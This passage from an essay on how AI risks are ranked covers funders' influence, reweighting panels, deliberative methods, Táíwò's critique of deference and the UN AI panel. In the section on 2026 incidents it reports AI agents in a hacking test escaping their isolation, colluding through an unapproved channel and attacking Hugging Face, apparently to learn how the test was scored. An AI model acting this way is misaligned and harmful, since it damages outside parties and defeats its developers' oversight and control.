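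The evidence about funding is clearer when it shows a particular decision. Hadshar reports that the institute moved questions about engineered and natural pathogens from the main tournament to a separate survey afterwards because its funders worried that the questions could spread dangerous information. That reason is respectable, and nothing suggests that the funders tried to change anyone's estimate. But they influenced which risks the participants debated, and a reader would not notice this from the probabilities alone.

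Replacing the forecasters with AI models would not remove the problem. The institute now publishes estimates of catastrophic risks from several leading models, which it says approach superforecasters' accuracy. Models have no careers to protect, but AI companies decide how to train them. Success on ordinary questions also tests a model's estimate of extinction risk no better than it tests a person's.

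### What the incidents of 2026 added

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. In the largest case, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it took about a week after the attack to identify its agents as the likely source.

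In 2022 the tournament's teams could only argue about such behaviour. One argument for a low estimate was that AI systems would have no ill intent. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. They did serious damage to someone else's security without any sign of wanting to hurt people, so the argument, though it may still be true, is less reassuring than it was.

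Another argument was that people would defend themselves. The evidence on this is mixed, because OpenAI at first missed what its agents were doing but contained them once it knew. A panel that divides the risk of catastrophe into steps should therefore raise its probabilities that isolation fails and that developers notice late. It has less reason to change its probability that nobody can stop the agents after that, since people did stop them.

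This reduces the need to trust anyone's authority. Before the incidents, someone who doubted that agents could escape a laboratory's controls had to weigh engineers' warnings against her suspicion of engineers. Now she can read what happened, and Hugging Face's staff can describe how it affected them. People have had some experience of loss of control, at least in its early stages.

The record has gaps. The agents were in a hacking test, and an agent that books flights may be much less likely to attack anyone. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many similar tests ended without trouble, so outsiders can't tell whether five break-ins happened in a hundred tests or in a million. The companies also hold most of the logs, which makes independent investigators such as METR important.

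Incidents like these could also settle part of the dispute about who judges such risks best. A panel could ask engineers, superforecasters, labellers and critics how many unauthorised break-ins by AI agents laboratories will disclose next year, then score their answers a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind because people can check them. If engineers did better than everyone else year after year, their judgments about the early steps would deserve more weight. Otherwise, their job titles would be a poor reason to give them more.

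## How a ranking can be changed

If a ranking is at fault, its makers can consult affected people about the list and the severity scale, reweight the panel's scores, deliberate with other people, publish several rankings side by side, or defer to the people affected. These remedies are ordered by how much control the original panel gives up, from least to most. Giving up more control doesn't always help, because each remedy addresses a different complaint.

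### Consulting affected people

Consultation addresses the complaint that rankers never asked the people who would have known. It works best before the panel fixes its list and severity scale. A labellers' association could propose an entry for trauma, or object to a scale that counts an injury only if the person goes to hospital. Consultation is also cheap, and the panel keeps control of every decision.

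Consultation can fail because the panel still controls the ranking. A panel that interviews fifty labellers and changes nothing has used their time to make its ranking look fairer. Inviting one of them to join may not help much. Suppose a panel of fifteen rates the harm of data work from 1 to 5. The labeller rates it 5 and the other fourteen members rate it 2, so the average is 2.2, compared with 2.0 without her. If her evidence persuades the others to raise their ratings to 3, the average rises to 3.1. Her vote adds 0.2 points and her evidence another 0.9, so she has little influence unless the others take her evidence seriously.

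Outsiders can recognise token consultation if the panel says in advance which decisions are still open, and afterwards publishes all the proposals with its reasons for accepting or refusing each one. A panel that refuses every proposal may have good reasons, and publishing them lets readers judge whether it does.

### Reweighting the panel

A panel can also change its ranking without recruiting anyone, by adjusting how much each member's score counts. Reweighting addresses the complaint that a narrow group dominates the average.

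Suppose that 79% of a panel comes from Europe and North America, as in the Delphi study. These members rate the severity of risk X at 3.5 and risk Y at 3.2 on average. The other members rate X at 3.0 and Y at 3.8. If *w* is the weight of the first group, the panel's scores are

X = 3.5*w* + 3.0(1 − *w*) and Y = 3.2*w* + 3.8(1 − *w*).

The scores are equal when 1.1*w* = 0.8, so *w* ≈ 0.73. If the first group has less weight than that, Y comes first.

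| Weight of Europe and North America | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (its share of the panel) | 3.40 | 3.33 | X |
| 73% | 3.36 | 3.36 | Equal |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.50 | Y |
| 14% (roughly its share of the world's population) | 3.07 | 3.72 | Y |

Nobody has changed their mind about either risk, so the order depends entirely on the weights. A panel that chooses the weights after seeing the scores can put either risk first. It would be more honest to publish the weight at which the order flips. Readers who think Europe and North America should get less than 73% of the weight would then know to rank Y first. If the order flipped only below 5%, few complaints about the panel's membership would justify changing it.

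Reweighting also can't add the views of people who weren't on the panel. If every region in the Delphi study had equal weight, each of the two African experts would count about 45 times as much as each of the 91 North American ones. If experts typically differ from their region's average by about one point, an average of two experts would typically be wrong by about 0.7 points, ten times the gap between X and Y on the original panel. Equal weights would therefore mostly amplify two people's opinions. Those two may also be university researchers who know no more about data work than their North American colleagues.

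### An earlier dispute over expert rankings

American environmental regulators faced a similar objection in the early 1990s. A 1987 report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded that officials too often considered environmental risks in isolation and reacted to political perceptions of them. The agency began to compare risks so it could spend more on the worst.

In November 1992 Resources for the Future, a research institute, held a conference where the EPA explained these plans and its critics proposed alternatives. Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the papers as *Worst Things First?* (1994). The participants generally agreed that there were several legitimate ways to decide where the money should go, but disagreed about whether those ways were compatible. They broadly acknowledged that the country was not ready to agree on how to set environmental priorities.

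The environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities, objected to expert ranking. In the book's chapter "Unequal Environmental Protection", Bullard (1994) argued that agencies should build environmental justice into their decisions. Other critics accepted that spending according to risk would benefit the greatest number of people, but argued that it would sacrifice minority communities, where unusually many people are vulnerable to pollution.

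An invented example shows how critics could have grounds to object to a ranking even if the experts made no mistake about the chemistry. Pollutant A gives a million people a one in 100,000 chance of dying, so it causes ten expected deaths. Pollutant B gives 2,000 people in one neighbourhood a one in 500 chance of dying, so it causes four. A ranking by expected deaths puts A first, though each resident of the neighbourhood faces 200 times the risk that A poses to anyone. The critics are objecting to a rule that adds up deaths regardless of how concentrated they are. The same rule would rank a severe harm to a few thousand data labellers below a slight harm to everyone who uses a chatbot.

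Brookings' *The Clash of Purposes* rejects the movement's larger claims, arguing that careful studies had not found regular or systematic ethnic bias in where companies put polluting facilities or which sites the government cleaned up. If that is right, it weakens the charge that racism explained the pattern, but not the objection about concentrated risk, because the neighbourhood's residents would be in just as much danger if the factory had arrived by accident.

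### Deliberating together

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that lets ordinary people compare risks. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explain that the categories in earlier exercises varied widely, the materials made comparison difficult, and nobody had tested whether another group would reach the same result. Most state and local exercises had also relied on representatives of interest groups, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team concentrated on members of the public.

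A typical session has five steps:

1. Researchers choose the risks and write a short summary sheet for each, covering attributes such as deaths, costs and how well scientists understand it.
2. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
3. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance, and the researchers calculate the order of risks that this implies. Participants compare it with their own order and consider why they differ.
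4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
5. Each participant makes a final ranking, which may depart from the group's.

The calculated order in the third step can reveal inconsistencies between a person's ranking and her stated priorities. Someone who ranks oil spills first but says deaths matter most will find pandemic flu above oil spills in her calculated order. She may have misread a sheet, or she may care more about wildlife than she had realised.

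Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at an invented middle school. Participants' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) repeated the exercise with five groups of eight or nine people in China, because differences between Americans and Chinese people in ways of thinking and social organisation might affect such decisions.

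In 2012 researchers tried it with 26 members of the American public, who spent five to six hours ranking ten threats to the United States and received $100 each. They formed three groups. Two met in California and one in Pittsburgh. These are some of the places that each group gave:

| Hazard | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 4 | 3 |
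| Hurricanes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The participants agreed more at the end than at the beginning. The average correlation between two people's rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in the first group, from 0.44 to 0.54 in the second and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. They reported learning more from the session than they had known beforehand, and said that different opinions had been welcome in the discussion. But their final rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than their own first attempts, so some of them may have given in to the group.

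They agreed least about the nuclear explosion, the only one of these five hazards that had never happened in any form. Some participants argued that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others replied that weapons have always spread and improved, so terrorists would eventually get a nuclear one. The summary sheets couldn't settle the question, since the researchers' estimates were more uncertain for this hazard than for any other. A group ranking AI risks would probably divide over runaway AI in the same way. The method can show that people disagree about likelihood rather than values, but it can't determine who is right.

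Deliberation answers the complaint that experts make value judgments on everyone's behalf. Cremer and Kemp's proposal for citizens' assemblies rests on the same idea. The method is weaker against the complaint about who defines the risks, because the researchers choose the list, the attributes and the wording of the sheets. They have usually included 6 to 14 risks because longer lists confuse people, so the Delphi study's 24 risks would be too many for one session. Participants can rank the listed risks well but have no chance to notice one that the researchers left out. Researchers could reduce this problem by consulting affected people before writing the sheets.

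Power can also distort the discussion. The 26 Americans were mostly strangers who had answered an advertisement, and none of them could lose a job over what they said. A labeller sitting opposite a director of the company that buys her work could lose hers. Separate sessions, followed by an exchange of written reasons, would protect her better than a round table.

Some people won't take part in deliberation about how to rank AI risks. Sætra and Danaher hope that the two sides of the AI debate could settle some disagreements by deliberating, perhaps by agreeing to acknowledge extinction risk but tolerate it for now. They doubt that critics such as Emily Bender would sit down to draw up a risk matrix, since she has said that people who worry about extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms. Other critics link the worry about extinction to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher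 see a slim chance of a narrower alliance, in which both sides support measures such as algorithm audits and limits on military AI without agreeing on a ranking.

### Publishing separate rankings

When people disagree about values, a panel doesn't have to merge their answers into one ranking. An expert panel, a labellers' association and a citizens' assembly could each publish its own, with reasons. This answers the complaint that one group's values are presented as everyone's, and it preserves disagreements that an average would hide.

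Keeping both rankings without weighing them against each other fails when someone has to spend money. Suppose a foundation has $10 million. The experts' ranking implies spending $8 million on a tail risk and $2 million on a present harm, while the association's implies $1 million and $9 million. If the foundation allocates half of its budget according to each ranking, it will spend $4.5 million on the tail risk and $5.5 million on the present harm. That is a sensible compromise, but it gives the two rankings equal weight. The foundation could also read both and follow the experts, in which case the association's ranking would be published but wouldn't affect the spending.

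Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), which 18 existential risk researchers signed after a workshop organised by research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They disagreed about methods, evidence, politics and the definition of existential risk, but argued that when evidence is this sparse, a field should pursue several approaches rather than rely on one, and that a few funders should not decide which approaches get support. They also called for more researchers from outside the United States and Northern Europe, and for respect for people who don't normally count as experts.

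The signatories admitted that this would require time and money, take power from the people who now have most of it, and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities. The last difficulty matters most for a ranking, because a community has to agree on an order before it can publish one.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised fair concerns. One wanted the signatories to say which approaches deserved more attention and which deserved their neglect. Another thought the signatories wanted only the kinds of diversity that the political left favours, and asked whether they would also welcome Trump supporters. A third observed that some unorthodox groups are louder than others and crowd out the quieter ones. Futerman replied that spreading the power to fund research would help, but accepted that it wouldn't solve the problem.

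The statement set no deadline, budget or target, so nobody can say whether its signatories have succeeded. Its main achievement may be that people with such different views signed it, including Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded and David Thorstad, a philosopher known for criticising longtermism.

### Deferring to affected groups

The most drastic remedy is epistemic deference, in which the panel adopts other people's judgment because of who they are or what they have lived through. A deferring panel would adopt the association's whole ranking, including where it puts engineered pandemics. This would answer the complaint that outsiders can't learn what affected people know, if that were true of every risk on the list.

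The best-known case against it is *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, in which the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to how people apply them. A journalist called Helen offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor who had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

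Immigration rules that favoured skilled workers let Táíwò's parents into the United States, and their qualifications helped him into advanced classes and then into university. About 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Táíwò argues that, because of this kind of selection, when people in a seminar or a newsroom defer to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is present, they usually defer to someone whose life has differed from most of the group's. He calls the result elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources.

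The choice of who represents a group can change a ranking substantially. For example, an outsourcing company might have 100 supervisors, who rate the harm of data work at 2 out of 5, and 900 labellers, who rate it at 4, for an average of 3.8. Conference organisers invite 30 of the supervisors, who speak better English and can travel, and nine of the labellers. The average among those invited is (30 × 2 + 9 × 4) ÷ 39 ≈ 2.5. A panel that deferred to them would believe it had listened to data workers, but it would mostly have adopted their supervisors' opinion.

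Táíwò concedes that the person in the room may still know more than everyone else there. If the panel had been about to score data work at 1.5, adopting 2.5 would be an improvement. But he thinks this is far too low a standard, because it takes for granted who gets into the room.

He also denies that suffering reliably teaches people anything. He writes that oppression "is not a prep school". Expecting a traumatised person to supply the right answer makes her carry alone a burden that everyone should share. It also means the people who defer to her can avoid responsibility, since any mistake will be hers.

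### Replies to Táíwò

Pearlman and Williams defend a narrower kind of deference in *Why You Ought to Defer*. They argue that when a member of a marginalised group testifies about an experience of marginalisation, people who don't share that experience have a duty to defer, though stronger reasons can override it. In their example, a non-binary person tells a restaurant owner that it is harmful to put mermaids and aliens on the sign for an all-gender toilet.

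Most of Táíwò's argument doesn't apply to this duty. Helen wanted to give him a story about experiences that neither of them had had, so he would not have been testifying about his own. Supervisors who describe what labelling does to other people aren't testifying about their own experiences either. But the duty's limits also make it less useful to critics of rankings, because it gives a panel no reason to adopt anyone's view of engineered pandemics, or of whether trauma is worse than poverty.

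Pearlman and Williams also separate believing testimony from acting on it, since people can have a duty to act on testimony they don't fully believe. A panel could therefore add a harm to its list at an association's request while it continues to investigate how common the harm is. The panel would do some extra work if the harm turned out to be rare, but it could spoil the ranking by leaving out a common one.

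In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole argue that even this goes too far, because people who defer consider the matter settled and stop looking for evidence. They may then hold the right belief without being able to defend it or recognise a similar harm elsewhere. Tilton and Toole want people to give marginalised speakers' testimony special weight on relevant subjects, and to investigate claims that surprise them. They also warn against dismissing speakers who contradict progressive opinion as victims of false consciousness.

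The triage example shows the difference between weighing testimony and deferring to it. One nurse's warning raised the fair panel's estimate of the danger only to 31%. A panel that deferred to the nurse would have been certain of the danger, would have been wrong about most of the tools that nurses reported, and would have had no reason to ask a second nurse.

Another reply is that Táíwò and epistemologists mean different things by deference. Táíwò criticises giving people attention and authority because of their visible identity. Epistemologists usually mean trusting someone whose expertise or experience gives good grounds for trust, as a patient trusts a surgeon. A labellers' association that has documented hundreds of cases could deserve that kind of trust about labelling. Táíwò's warning about selection still applies, since a panel should know whether the supervisors run the association.

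Táíwò's alternative is to build new institutions that produce knowledge. His example is the tap water in Flint, which became contaminated after the city changed its source in 2014. Michigan's environmental department, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe and published a report that left out two contaminated samples. The official in charge of the change was Black, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them. Residents distributed sampling kits to their neighbours and worked with scientists who had the laboratories to analyse the samples. Together they showed that the official report was false. Continued campaigning led to the replacement of pipes and a settlement of about $600 million.

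Labellers could work with epidemiologists in the same way to measure how common trauma is in their trade. This would produce better evidence than a panel's guess or one witness's story, and no one would have to defer to anyone else. But it would take years and money, and it would help only with harms that people can already measure.

### What institutions have changed

The United Nations has gone furthest in changing who assesses AI's risks. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region. The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist, and governments appoint the members. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full assessment is due in 2027.

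The report covers a wide range of harms. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report's seven subjects include economic effects, security, human rights, culture and child safety, and the panel warned in its press release that evidence about AI does not necessarily reflect local realities. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* lists some of the findings: developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, errors in machine translation can affect diagnoses, sexual deepfakes are circulating more often, and few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous AI.

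The panel is regionally broad and still takes catastrophic risk seriously. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes his co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, as saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. Since Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, that report and the panel's don't give fully independent support for his concerns. It is also hard to tell whether the panel's membership led to its attention to languages, because no narrower panel wrote a version for comparison.

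Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report presents a smooth consensus and notes only that no member endorses every point. Readers therefore can't see whether members from different regions disagreed, and they would need to know this to reweight the panel's conclusions or compare separate ones. Tucker and colleagues also criticize the report for warning against relying on AI developers' own safety assessments and then using developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities.

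A wider panel can still depend on a few donors. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

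McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk is political, and that the UN treats the spread of AI to poorer countries as inevitable and necessary. New panel members alone won't solve this problem. The panel's report warns that a few firms hold too much power, but it also encourages countries in the Global South to adopt technology that those firms largely supply. A panel that didn't see adoption as inevitable or necessary might list it as a risk.

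In February 2026 India hosted the fourth international AI summit, the first in the Global South. Britain had called the first summit, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, while India called its own the AI Impact Summit. A new host can evidently choose a broader theme, though South Korea and France had already dropped "safety" from the title. Governments use the summits to make declarations and don't score risks there, so it would be hard to show that the change of host moved any harm up a ranking.

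Companies and governments with the most control over advanced AI have taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures by itself requires a company to consult anyone it might harm, or to explain why it tests for one danger and not another.

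The UN panel has members from every region but can't make a company do anything. The six companies, all American, can delay a model or add a safeguard immediately. The external auditor is the most practical link between the two, because an auditor needs a list of risks to check. A company could let affected groups help write that list, and could publish the entries it rejected.
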